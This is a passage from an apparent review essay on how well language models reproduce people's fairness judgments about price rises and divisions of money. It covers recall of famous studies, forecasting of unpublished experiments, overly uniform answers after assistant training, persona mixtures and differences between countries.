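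Horton and colleagues take this as evidence that models don't just repeat what they have read. It does show that a result can be in the training text without the model reproducing it. However, the prompt asked which division the model preferred, not what the players in 2002 had chosen. A model can recall a finding without answering in line with it, as the answers about whether Ann or Barbara would leave suggest. The choices in a handful of dictator games are also far less well known than the 82 percent result for the shovel question.

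A researcher can also ask a model directly what it remembers. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) did this with Claude Opus 4.7 for 180 papers, and the model reported recalling 14 of them. None of its 14 estimates of the papers' main effects came within 0.20 standard deviations of the original, so a model can evidently recognize a paper without knowing its numbers.

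The same check would work for the 1986 surveys. If a model gave 82 percent for the shovel but was far off for the peanut butter or the gardener, its memory would cover only the famous story, and the others could still serve as a test. If it gave an accurate figure, the researcher couldn't rule out that the model uses that figure when it gives a verdict, but this wouldn't prove that it does.

### Predicting results before publication

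The best evidence against simple recall comes from experiments whose results no model could have read. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In each experiment, different groups saw different versions of some material and then answered questions. GPT-4 answered the same questions in the role of a representative sample of Americans, after seeing one version or another. The difference between its average answers for each version was the predicted effect. Across 476 effects, the predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did.

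The published version, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Correlations stayed high for studies not yet published or posted online when GPT-4's training data ended. They were lower in a separate set of 15 megastudies (large projects that test many treatments side by side), but comparable to those of expert forecasters.

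A high correlation still allows large errors of a particular kind. Suppose every prediction is exactly twice the real effect:

predicted effect = 2 × real effect.

Predictions can have a perfect correlation of 1 with the real effects and still all be wrong, for example if each predicted effect is twice the real one. Something like this happened with GPT-4, which systematically overestimated the effects. It was good at predicting which changes to a message would matter and in which direction, but not by how much. On paired vignettes, a model like this would meet the standard of same direction but not the standard of same change, because its judgments would shift by a different amount than people's.

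A model that accurately predicts the results of unpublished experiments can't be recalling those results, but it may still be recalling general lessons, because new experiments often test familiar ideas. A model that had learned enough of these lessons from textbooks could predict most such experiments and still fail on a story in which the usual lesson doesn't apply.

Two other studies suggest that this ability depends on the model and the subject. In *Can large language models help predict results* (2024), Lippert, Dreber and colleagues had models forecast the findings of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, almost the same as the 0.87 for 119 human experts, while GPT-3.5's had a correlation of only 0.07. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025), Chen, Hu and Lu report 78 percent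 accuracy on 276 field experiments from the economics literature. Their model was less accurate on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, and the last two are close to questions of fairness. The experiments were already published, so recall may have helped the model on the other topics.

The newest test, *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026), is much stricter about dates. For each model, Vivalt used only papers whose results first became public after the model's training data ended. The models were given the plans that researchers had registered before running their studies and asked to forecast the size of each effect. On 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect from the other papers. No model reported recalling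 a result from the papers Vivalt kept, although models did recall some from papers excluded because of earlier disclosures.

Current models can therefore predict many findings that they cannot have memorized. But Vivalt asked for estimates of what happened to people, and a model that predicts people's opinions well may not apply their standard when it makes its own judgments.

### When the familiar setting disappears

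The main evidence that human-like answers are fragile comes from *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a working paper in a Federal Reserve series. The researchers had ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, play a version of the dictator game. Player A offers Player B a share of a pot, and if B refuses, A keeps everything. A refusal costs A nothing, so a selfish player would offer zero. Most of the models offered close to half. The researchers estimated that nearly all the models showed a stronger aversion to unequal outcomes than people typically do in such experiments.

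Cook and colleagues then presented the same mathematical problem as a different situation, a technique they call prompt masking. In one version, a currency trader can offer a buyer a discount on a holding, and receives the holding's full market value if the buyer refuses. The models' offers moved toward zero, and those of both Llama 4 models fell to zero in the currency versions.

Some evidence suggests that the original offers came partly from recall. When asked for their reasons, models often cited the academic literature. Phi 4 defended an offer of 40 percent by noting that offers of 40 to 50 percent are commonly accepted. That is relevant in the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but not in this game, where A keeps the pot after a refusal. Cook and colleagues conclude from the models' written reasoning that masking worked at least partly by steering the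 models away from what they knew of these games.

However, the masks changed more than the game's appearance. They made the other party more anonymous and distant, which reduces sharing among people too, and Cook and colleagues did not try to separate the effects of knowledge and preference. The masks also changed who seemed entitled to the money. In the original, two players "must divide" a pot that neither is said to own, but in the trading version the trader already holds the currency. Someone who judged by baselines would see an equal split as natural in the original and as an unexplained gift in the trading version. The models' shift toward zero could therefore reflect sensitivity to entitlement, which a fairness test is meant to detect.

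Some of the instability also had nothing to do with recognizing the game. Llama 4 Scout recommended offering about 1 percent when it advised Player A but offered about 45 percent when it played A itself, although the game was equally easy to recognize in both roles. Changing its role moved the answer almost as far as a mask could. A single change of setting is therefore poor evidence about memorization unless the researcher can compare the model's response with people's responses to the same change.

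### Preferences and beliefs in more advanced models

Newer models might recall more of the literature, because they are larger and were trained on more text. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues gave twelve models sixteen classic questions from psychology. Six were about preferences, such as whether to accept a gamble, and ten about beliefs, such as estimating a probability. The researchers classed an answer as rational if it followed standard economic theory, and as human-like if it departed from that theory in the way people usually do.

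More advanced models answered questions about preferences more like people do. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. But when the questions were about beliefs, the more advanced models' answers were less human-like and more often correct. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two of the ten belief questions, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten.

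The questions about preferences and those about probability both come from famous research, so a model that repeated what most participants said would answer both as people do. The advanced models did not, but they could still have recalled some answers, since textbooks print the right answer to a probability puzzle next to the common mistake. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human, while more data and computing power help them find correct answers about probability.

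In one of their experiments, models could not have recalled particular answers, because the test used hundreds of newly generated random sequences. The models saw each sequence as a graph and forecast the next values. The smaller models overestimated how long a high or low value would persist, as people do, while the larger models' estimates were close to correct. A model can therefore make a human-like error without having memorized the case.

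In another experiment, Bini and colleagues told models to act as rational investors and gave them a summary of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses from a reference point. They added that a rational investor should avoid the mistakes the theory describes. On three questions about gains and losses, rational answers fell by about 29 percent and human-like answers rose by about 20 percent. The researchers suspect information overload. But the summary may also have prompted the behavior it described, and a vignette that a model recognizes could have the same effect without a summary.

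None of the sixteen questions is about fairness, and the newest models tested are GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3, all several generations old. Fairness questions can also fall on both sides of the division. Whether a wage cut is unfair has no correct answer, so it resembles a preference, but what a raise is worth after inflation can be calculated. If the pattern holds, advanced models should come closer to people on the photocopying pair but could move further away on the inflation pair, where people's answers do not follow that calculation.

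### Designs that separate the explanations

When people write new stories to test a model, it cannot simply recall published answers to them. Xiao and colleagues did this for ownership, and the models' answers shifted in the same direction as people's when the material changed from grass to gold, though only about half as far. Memorized percentages can't easily explain this shift. No comparable set of new stories exists for prices and wages. Anyone writing one should change the characters, goods and amounts, because a model may still recognize the shovel story if only the shovel is replaced.

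The human answers should also be newer than the model's training data. Ensuring this takes work. In Vivalt's selection, only 39 of 100 candidate records had sufficiently detailed plans and no sign of earlier results. The story has to be new too, because a model could answer a new survey about the shovel story from the results of the old one.

If researchers repeat a famous experiment and find no effect, a model that follows the original paper will still predict one, whereas a model that has learned how people behave should not. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 on studies from Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated psychology experiments. The project's results had been public for years by then, so the model's training data could have included the failed replications as well as the original findings. A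 cleaner test would use replications published after a model's training ends.

To distinguish the gouging lesson from a habit of judging by baselines, a researcher needs cases where the two lead to different verdicts. Even new stories and recent surveys don't help if both lead to the same one. The stories below are invented for illustration.

| Story | Lesson about price gouging | Dual entitlement |
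|---|---|---|
| After a flood, a shop raises the price of a camping stove by $10; its own costs have not changed | Unfair | Unfair |
| After a flood, a shop raises the price of a camping stove by $10 because each stove now costs it $10 more | Unfair | Acceptable |
| A piano teacher raises a pupil's fee by $10 after learning that the family has moved next door and is unlikely to leave | No objection | Unfair |
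| A piano teacher raises a pupil's fee by $10 because renting the room for each lesson now costs $10 more | No objection | Acceptable |

The published shovel, bakery and sunscreen stories all belong in the first row, where the lesson and the rule give the same verdict. The stories in the second and third rows can show which one a model uses. A model that had learned only the lesson would object to both stove stories and accept both fee increases, while one that judged by baselines would object to one story in each pair and accept the other.

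People may not always judge the pairs as the rule predicts. Hardship made objections more common in the Florida survey, so some people would probably object to the more expensive stove even when the shop gains nothing. The model's answers should therefore be compared with those of people who have read the same four stories, not with the rule.

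## Disagreement between people, and whether models keep it

A model that always calls the $20 shovel unfair leaves out the 18 percent of Canadians who accepted the price. That doesn't matter if a researcher only wants the most common verdict. But a shop considering a price rise would want to know whether all of its customers will object or only four in five. Anyone trying to explain the verdicts also needs the dissenters' answers, because dissenters may follow a different rule or start from a different baseline.

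A common way of scoring models rewards this. Suppose researchers count how often a model gives the same answer as a randomly chosen respondent. A model that always says "unfair" scores 82 percent on the shovel story. One that says "unfair" in 82 percent of its runs, just as the population does, scores only

0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18 ≈ 0.70.

### The "correct answer" effect

In an early test, Park and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 on 14 studies from Many Labs 2, about 1,000 times each at temperature 1. In six of the studies, the answers to a key question were so uniform that the researchers could not run their planned analysis. They had expected the runs to vary somewhat as participants do. In the other eight studies, the model reproduced three of the original findings.

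They called this the "correct answer" effect, because GPT-3.5 answered questions of taste, politics and morality almost as if they had one correct answer, like 2 + 2. They used the term when at least 99 percent of runs gave the same answer. The table compares GPT-3.5's answers to some of these questions with those of the Many Labs 2 participants.

| Answer | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, options reversed |
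|---|---|---|---|
| Would rather kiss a favorite movie star than get $50 | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Would travel to a distant store for a discount on a cheap item | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| Would travel to a distant store for the same discount on an expensive item | 32% | 100% | Over 99% |
| May push a man in front of a trolley to save five people | 17% | 0% | Under 1% |
| Identifies as conservative | 23% | Over 99% | 0% |

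The store questions come as a pair, like the fairness vignettes. Both offer the same saving, but people were 17 points more willing to travel when the saving was on the cheaper item. GPT-3.5 always chose to travel, so its answers did not differ between the two questions.

Six of the nine uniform answers held when Park and colleagues reversed the order of the options. The answer to the political question changed from nearly all conservative to nearly all liberal, so a uniform answer need not reflect a stable view.

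Newer models are also far more uniform than people. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models more than 2,200 everyday dilemmas from users asking for advice. Ten people chose between two courses of action in each dilemma, and each model answered 20 times in its own words. Where people were evenly divided, on average more than 91 percent of a model's runs still recommended the same action. Pooling ten models from different families added little disagreement, since at least 83 percent of them recommended the same action. In ten coin flips, the more common side comes up about 62 percent of the time on average. The researchers had told the models to commit to one action, and they don't argue that an assistant's advice should mirror public disagreement. But their result, like the low variance among models in the ownership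 study, means that a panel of different models represents a divided public poorly.

### Stronger effects from less disagreement

Uniform answers can also exaggerate a story's influence. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, had GPT-4 play the participants in 154 scenario experiments from psychology and management journals. Of 417 main effects that were significant among people, 76 percent were significant in the same direction for GPT-4. But GPT-4's effects were on average 1.43 times as large as the original ones, and only 19 percent of its confidence intervals contained the original effect. Of the effects that were not significant among people, 72 percent were significant for GPT-4.

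Part of this may come from how psychologists measure effects. They often divide the difference between two groups' average answers by the spread of answers within the groups:

standardized effect = difference between averages ÷ standard deviation.

If a model's average answer shifts as much as people's does but its answers vary half as much, its standardized effect is twice as large. In an extreme case from Park and colleagues, people judged the giver of an expensive scarf more generous than the giver of a cheap coat, with a standardized effect of 0.78, compared with 9.25 for GPT-3.5. Across the 154 experiments, the average effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.24 for people and 0.32 for GPT-4. With two equal groups, answers that varied about a quarter less would produce that difference even if GPT-4 reacted no more strongly to the stories than people did.

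Cui and colleagues also report that GPT-4's confidence intervals were narrower than those in the original studies in 97 percent of cases. This is weaker evidence of uniformity, because they collected one and a half times as many answers as the original studies, and a larger sample alone narrows the interval around a correlation.

### Sharing a treasure

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study directly about fairness, used existing judgments from 150 people, mostly in the United States and Canada. Each person imagined being one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure, and saw what every item was worth to them and which items they had received. Some then said whether their share was acceptable, and others said whether they would swap it for another pirate's. Each person answered ten questions, and the researchers put the same 1,500 questions to each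 model in the same order.

The models gave the same answer as the matching person 55 to 67 percent of the time. They did best when the share was very small or was worth more than half of the treasure, which is also where people agreed most with one another. This is partly a result of how the score works, because a model has no information about which person it is paired with. When people are evenly split, it will match only half of them on average.

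The less extreme shares still show a real difference. The table gives the percentage of shares that people and two of the models judged fair, counting a refusal to swap as judging the share fair.

| What the share guarantees | People | DeepSeek-70B | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other pirate has a share you would prefer | 81% | 82% | 100% |
| At least a quarter of the total value | 66% | 58% | 47% |
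| A quarter of the value if you got one more item | 48% | 42% | 1% |
| At least the worst pile if you divided everything into four as evenly as possible | 46% | 42% | 1% |
| No share you would prefer, if you ignore one item in it | 39% | 34% | 4% |

People were split almost evenly on the weaker guarantees, but GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model in the study, almost always rejected them. A substantial fraction of people also made swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, while most models never did.

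DeepSeek-70B's percentages look like people's, but each one combines answers about many different shares. A model could produce the 42 percent figure by always accepting 42 percent of the shares and always rejecting the rest. Since Han and colleagues ran this model at temperature 0, most of the variation is probably between different shares rather than between repeated answers to the same share.

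Han and colleagues also tried to bring two models closer to people by fine-tuning them (training them further) on 1,190 of the human answers. Before fine-tuning, Phi-4 mostly said that its share was not acceptable. Afterward it always said "yes", the more common human answer, however good or bad the share was. Gemma 3's accuracy on the swap questions dropped by more than 40 percent. They conclude that the training led to imitation of the most common answer, and suspect that the dataset was too small.

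The temperature of 0 may have contributed, since it hides any minority answer the fine-tuned Phi-4 had learned. The model's probabilities would be a better guide to what it learned than its answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on examples can increase or reduce the variety of a model's output to bring it closer to the target, depending on the model and the data. It has no built-in tendency to narrow the output.

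### Why the answers are narrow

The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant is the best-supported cause. In one common form of it, raters choose between pairs of replies, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A penalty, whose strength is β, discourages it from straying far from its starting point. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved what this does when raters disagree. If a share *p* of them prefer one of two replies, the best possible model under this training has

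odds of the preferred reply = starting odds × (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))^(1/β).

With β at 0.1, a typical value, training raises the raters' odds to the tenth power at its optimum. If 80 percent prefer one reply and the starting odds are even, the model produces that reply 99.9999 percent of the time. Real training may stop short of this optimum. Raters may also prefer a reply for its clarity or tone, so an 80 percent preference for a reply that says "unfair" doesn't mean that 80 percent think the price is unfair. Still, the proof shows that a minority's preference can almost disappear from the model's replies even if the raters represent the public perfectly. Slocum and colleagues devised a variant that controls variety separately. In their tests, it made a small model's writing more varied with less loss of quality than raising the temperature did.

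Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, tested this cause by comparing three models before and after assistant training. The models answered 59 American survey questions about the economy in their own words, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's categories. The average total variation distance from people's real answers was 0.26 before the training and 0.42 after it. Spreading the answers evenly over the four options would have scored 0.27, so the untrained versions kept more variety but matched people's answers only slightly better than an even spread. The untrained versions did better on a measure that gives credit for near misses. It is still unclear which stage of the training moves the answers further from people's, and outside researchers can't repeat the comparison on companies' most advanced models because the untrained versions aren't released.

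Sampling seems to matter less. The trained models' replies remained repetitive even though Grief-Albert and colleagues had already raised the temperature to 1.5. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), varying the temperature from 0 to 1.5 had no effect distinguishable from chance on the overall match with people, though there were only 30 simulated respondents per setting. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that higher temperatures greatly reduced the number of questions with a single repeated answer but produced more invalid replies. These findings are compatible. A higher temperature helps if the minority answer still has a probability of, say, 10 percent, but in the example with the raters, restoring the original 80–20 split would take a temperature of 10.

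The answer format can't be the whole explanation, since answers were also narrow in the two studies that let models reply in their own words. But it does make a difference. Chen and colleagues asked models to play Americans with given traits, and the pooled answers were much closer to the real survey when models gave a probability for each option than when they chose one. The average gap, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions, fell from 0.056–0.090 to 0.011–0.023.

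### Personas and calibrated mixtures

Persona prompts are the usual way to make a model's answers vary more, but simple ones can fail completely. Park and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 random combinations of traits such as age, race, religion and education, and in all 982 runs it still answered that pushing the man was impermissible. More detailed personas can help. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), models without a persona had an average entropy of 1.24 bits on a five-point scale (0 means every answer is the same; 2.32 means all five are equally common). Basing the personas on one other questionnaire raised the average to 2.01, close to the 2.20 for people.

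Personas tend to exaggerate differences between groups, so their answers can vary as much as people's do overall and still vary too little within each group. In the American data used by Chen and colleagues, people's politics explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in their confidence in banks, but among simulated people it explained up to 67 percent. This exaggeration is called caricature, and GPT-4's answers about the shovel, which depended mostly on the persona's politics, may have the same fault. Assistant training may contribute to it. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that differences between groups were about 70 percent of their real size before the training, which is flattening, and about twice their real size after it.

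Personas that state a motive can change fairness judgments in less stereotyped ways. When Han and colleagues described Gemini 2.5 Pro's character as generous, its acceptance of shares one item short of a quarter rose from 0 to 37 percent. Its acceptance of more than half of the treasure fell from 100 to 37 percent.

Horton and colleagues went a step further and chose the proportions of such personas to fit human data. They began with six dictator games and three personas, which cared only about the total payoff, only about equality or only about their own payoff. For each model, they recorded the share of each persona's runs that chose the first option in each game. They then searched for weights that minimize

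Σ (*w*₁*e* + *w*₂*q* + *w*₃*s* − *h*)²,

where the sum runs over the games, *e*, *q* and *s* are the three personas' shares, and *h* is the human share. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The best mixture for GPT-4o was 37 percent total payoff, 10 percent equality and 53 percent self-interest. For the other three models, the equality persona got no weight at all. This doesn't mean that people don't care about equality, since different motives often lead to the same choice.

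The researchers then tested the mixtures on two-stage games, in which one player either settles the division or leaves it to the other. The mean squared error was 0.094, compared with 0.182 for the same models without personas. The square roots of these figures give a typical miss of about 31 percentage points with personas and 43 without. The weights therefore improved predictions in games they had not been fitted to, though a miss of 31 points could still mean predicting 51 percent when the true figure was 82.

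Some of the improvement may come just from having varied answers, whatever the motives behind them. A model that gives the same answer every time can make very large errors, which count heavily once squared. On the six original games, choosing by coin flip would have given a mean squared error of about 0.074. Testing a coin-flipping sample on the two-stage games would show how much the motives add.

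The method comes from *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025), which explains why a test on new games is essential. Telling a model to "randomly offer between $6 and $9" might exactly reproduce people's offers when there is $20 to divide, but makes no sense when there is $5. In the paper's experiments on strategic games, personas based on historical figures or personality types sometimes matched people in one game and failed in others. Mixtures of personas based on how many steps ahead a player reasons cut the prediction error in four new games by 53 to 73 percent.

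### How little one percentage shows

A mixture of a strict and a tolerant persona fitted to the shovel story alone would have the same weakness, because many mixtures could produce the 82 percent objection rate, just as many splits between left-leaning Canadians and others could. The strict persona could make up 70 percent of the mixture if it always objected and the tolerant one objected 40 percent of the time, or 90 percent if they objected 90 and 10 percent of the time, respectively.

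Adding the lettuce story rules out some populations. The ones below are invented, and the last row gives the 1986 figures.

| Population | Shovels: unfair | Lettuce: unfair |
|---|---|---|
| 82% object to any price rise, 18% accept any | 82% | 82% |
| 82% judge by the baseline, 18% accept any price rise | 82% | 0% |
| 21% object to any price rise, 61% judge by the baseline, 18% accept any | 82% | 21% |
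| Everyone is alike and answers partly by chance | 82% | 21% |
| Canadians | 82% | 21% |

Both totals fit a society divided into three camps, but they also fit one in which everyone is equally undecided. Data on each person's answers could distinguish the two. If researchers asked about the shovel again a few weeks later, everyone in the divided society would repeat their answer, but only about 70 percent of the undecided would. Nobody in the divided society would accept the shovel price and object to the lettuce price, whereas about 4 percent of the undecided would. Each Canadian answered up to five fairness questions, so the original records may have contained such combinations of answers, but the two 1986 papers report only totals.

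Individual answers would also allow a stricter test of personas. Chen and colleagues compared their models with a table that predicts the most common answer among real people with the same traits. The table was right for 59 percent of the Americans, and the best model only matched it. A persona that predicts answers no better than such a table isn't simulating a person, even if the totals look right.

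Subgroup data would show whether the models understate or exaggerate the differences between, say, left and right. Such mistakes matter in practice. When Chen and colleagues used the models to find the group that held an attitude most strongly, the models picked the wrong group in about half of the American cases. The 1986 samples would be too small to test this even if the researchers had recorded people's politics. If the 107 respondents to the shovel story had split evenly into two political camps, the margin of error on the difference between them would have been about 15 percentage points.

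## Differences between countries and periods

The people who objected to the $20 shovel were adults living around Toronto and Vancouver in the mid-1980s. Researchers have since asked people elsewhere about similar price rises. Some of the Canadian judgments are common almost everywhere, but others vary enough that a model's judgments could match those of people in Toronto but not those of another population.

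### Surveys of people since 1986

*Popular Attitudes toward Free Markets* (Shiller, Boycko and Korobov, 1991) reports a telephone survey that asked random samples of people in Moscow and New York the same questions in May 1990, when the Soviet Union still had a planned economy. The samples were 391 Russians and 361 Americans, according to Eyster and colleagues. The Soviet respondents were less warm toward business and somewhat less willing to settle personal problems with money, but Shiller and colleagues found no difference between the two groups on whether price increases may be unfair. *Popular Attitudes Toward Free Markets in Iran, the Former Soviet Union* (1995) reports that a repeat of the survey in Tehran in 1994 again found similar views on the fairness of profiteering.

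Surveys in Western Europe found similar views on price rises. Eyster and colleagues cite a survey of 1,750 Swiss and German households, who disliked price rises that widened the seller's markup. In *Perceptions of price fairness*, Gielissen, Dutilh and Graafland (2008) surveyed 307 people in the Netherlands, who thought a price rise was fair when the seller's costs had risen but unfair when demand had risen.

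Opinions on falling costs are harder to compare. In a 1991 survey that Eyster and colleagues describe, 189 American business students considered a shop that sells a rug for $200. The shop's cost rises by $20, it raises the price to $220, and then the cost falls back. On a scale from −3 to +3, the students rated returning to $200 at +2.3 and staying at $220 at −0.4. The rug customers had paid $200 before, which gives them a claim to that price that the Canadian table buyers lacked.

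In another American survey, a factory that sold a table for $150 saved $20 on materials, and respondents put the new fair price at $138. This may be no stricter than the Canadian answers to a similar question, though it looks stricter. If half of a group would leave the price at $150, a third would cut it to $130 and the rest chose $140, the average would be about $142.

### Price rises during the pandemic

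In November and December 2020, when people were seeing prices rise during shortages, Snir, Levy and colleagues surveyed 904 Americans and 1,043 Israelis for *Price Gouging or Market Forces?* (2024). Respondents used the four answer options from 1986 to judge increases of about 30 percent on five goods, including face masks, hand sanitizer and chicken. The survey attributed each increase to higher demand or to a shortage caused by lockdowns, or gave no reason. Each person saw only one of these versions for each good.

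| Respondents | Higher demand: unfair | Higher cost or short supply: unfair | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadians, 1984–85 (shovels and lettuce) | 82% | 21% | 61 points |
| Americans, 2020 | 56.3% | 45.7% | 10.6 points |
| Israelis, 2020 | 82.4% | 67.5% | 14.9 points |

People in all three groups objected less when the cause of the price increase was on the supply side, but the size of the difference varied enormously. Some of that variation comes from the stories. The lettuce grocer passes on exactly 30 cents of extra cost, while a shortage caused by a lockdown doesn't necessarily raise the shop's costs. A shop that raised the price of masks it had bought cheaply would profit from the shortage, and the increase would not be justified under dual entitlement.

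When the survey gave no reason for the price increase, 56.9 percent of the Americans and 82.3 percent of the Israelis objected, almost exactly as many as when demand had risen. So people didn't assume that an unexplained increase covered a cost. This helps interpret the shovel story, which doesn't mention the store's costs either.

The Americans' answers depended more on the product than on the reason for the increase. Across the three versions, 37 percent objected to the increase for chicken and 68 percent to the one for toilet paper. Israelis objected to nearly every increase, including the one for Dijon mustard (78 percent), which the researchers added because it was neither scarce nor in unusual demand. Snir and colleagues suggest that Israelis resent any increase because their country is already expensive. Neither sample was random. The Americans came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a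 website where people do small paid tasks, and the Israelis from a business news site and social media.

Buccafusco, Hemel and Talley (2021), in *Price Gouging in a Pandemic*, repeated the shovel story word for word. In May 2020 they surveyed 656 Americans, also through Mechanical Turk, and 65 of them judged the shovel prices. Each considered three prices in random order: the old $15, the original story's increase to $20, and an increase to $50. Fewer than half called $20 unfair.

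The order in which people saw the prices explains part of the gap from 1986. Among people who saw $20 before $50, 62 percent objected to the $20 price. The pattern was the same for an ice scraper and hand sanitizer. Depending on the product, between 50 and 67 percent objected to an increase of a third when they saw it first, and between 16 and 41 percent when they had already seen the larger increase. Order could affect a model's answers in the same way when it judges several prices in one conversation.

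The remaining drop from 82 to 62 percent is uncertain. Only about half of the 65 people can have seen $20 first, so the margin of error on the 62 percent is roughly 17 points. If the drop is real, its cause is unclear, because the country, the decade and the survey method all changed. Buccafusco and colleagues suggest that online auctions and surge pricing have accustomed people to prices that follow demand. That would fit Kahneman and colleagues' prediction that a practice can cause outrage at first and later become normal.

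The figures differ even within one country and one year. In the experiments by Buccafusco and colleagues, 43 percent of 467 people objected when the price of a bottle of hand sanitizer rose from $3 to $4. In the survey by Snir and colleagues, 68 percent of the Americans objected to a similar percentage increase for the same product. Many people in the first group had just considered a $10 bottle, which probably made $4 seem reasonable.

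A model that gave the same answers as the Canadians to the shovel story would be at a total variation distance of 0.20 from the Americans who saw $20 first. If it also copied the Canadians' 61-point difference between price increases caused by demand and those caused by supply, it would react to the reason for an increase far more strongly than either sample from 2020. The 82 percent figure alone would not show this, because it also fits the Israelis.

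### Who gets the extra money

Several later surveys changed who benefits from a price increase. When Buccafusco and colleagues told some people that the extra profit from the $4 sanitizer would pay for leave for workers affected by Covid-19, fewer than one in five called the increase unfair. Dual entitlement predicts this change in judgment, because customers still paid the extra dollar but the store no longer kept it. However, sympathy for the workers would also explain it.

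Other results are harder to explain with the 1986 account. Gielissen and colleagues found that the Dutch respondents judged increases to be fairer when they benefited poor people or small organizations. Jauernig, Uhl and Pies (2024), in *When Goliath sells to David*, compared a wholesaler who charges 30 percent more for face masks because of a pandemic with a care worker who gets 30 percent more pay for the same reason. Participants thought the care worker's increase was fairer. The difference followed from how powerful each seemed to them, and the researchers could not explain it by how rich or calculating each seemed.

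Neither the wholesaler nor the care worker had higher costs, so a rule based only on baselines and gains would treat them alike. People therefore seem to give some consideration to the weaker party when they judge fairness, though most of the Canadians sided with a landlord against a tenant on a fixed income.

People agreed much more strongly about two methods of rationing. Of the 67 people whom Buccafusco and colleagues asked, 97 percent accepted a limit of one bottle of sanitizer per customer, and 82 percent called an online auction of the remaining bottles unfair. Kahneman and colleagues had also found that people strongly disliked auctions.

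People's dislike of unequal prices also depends somewhat on which price they treat as normal. *Does everyone have a price?* (Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) reports a representative Dutch survey of 1,233 people about online shops that charge different customers different prices for the same product. More than 80 percent found this unacceptable to some extent. About 65 percent did when the question described the practice as a discount.

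### Asking a model to answer as another country

Researchers who want a model to represent a particular population usually name the country in the prompt. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the answers of Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google. They gave it questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, family and politics, and placed its answers on a well-known map of national values. One axis of the map runs from traditional to secular values, and the other runs from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression.

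When the prompt asked how a typical person would answer, the answers fell in the Catholic European part of the map. When it named a country, they moved only part of the way toward that country's real position. Simulated people from a country also varied much less in their answers than real people from that country.

Abels and colleagues gave models descriptions of people's values instead of their nationality. They took real respondents' answers to the questions used to make the map, turned each answer into a short description, and had models answer other questions as those people. This reduced errors for most combinations of model and country, especially for countries such as Ghana that are poorly represented in training text. The answers still varied too little, so the researchers adjusted their probabilities afterward.

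Raising the temperature would have made the answers more varied, but it would also have changed their average. Suppose a model gives the answers 1 (completely fair) to 4 (very unfair) probabilities of 4, 6, 20 and 70 percent, for an average of 3.56. At temperature 2 the average drops to 3.11, so the simulated country seems more tolerant merely because of a setting. To prevent this, Abels and colleagues replace each probability *p*ₖ with

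*q*ₖ ∝ *p*ₖ^(1/*T*) × exp(*β* *r*ₖ),

where *r*ₖ is the number of the answer, *T* is the temperature, and *β* is whatever value restores the original average. The adjustment can correct the spread of a country's answers but leaves any error in their average untouched.

### Flattening and caricature between countries

Matching each country fairly well doesn't guarantee that the differences between countries are right. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, propose a measure of those differences. For each question, they average the countries' response distributions and calculate how far each country is from that average. The distance they use is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which, like total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For distributions *p* and *q*, it is

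JSD(*p*, *q*) = *H*((*p* + *q*) ÷ 2) − ½*H*(*p*) − ½*H*(*q*),

where *H* is the entropy in bits. The mean over all countries and questions is the spread, and the final measure is

preservation = simulated spread ÷ human spread.

A result below 100 percent means flattening, and one above 100 percent means caricature.

The researchers tested four open-weight models on six World Values Survey questions for six countries, including Argentina, India and Kenya, and on a 50-question personality test for three countries. They simulated 300 people per country with each of three methods.

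| What the prompt contains | Simulated spread as a share of the human spread |
|---|---|
| Only that the person was born in the country and lives there | 184–501% |
| A one-line character, assigned to the country and expanded into a profile | 44–99% |
| A detailed profile drawn from the same list of traits for every country | 14–59% |

The detailed profiles reduced the differences between countries in every test, probably in part because the researchers drew the traits without regard to country. Yet this method usually came closest to the real answers on standard measures of accuracy within each country, so a researcher who looked only at those measures would have chosen the method that made the countries most alike.

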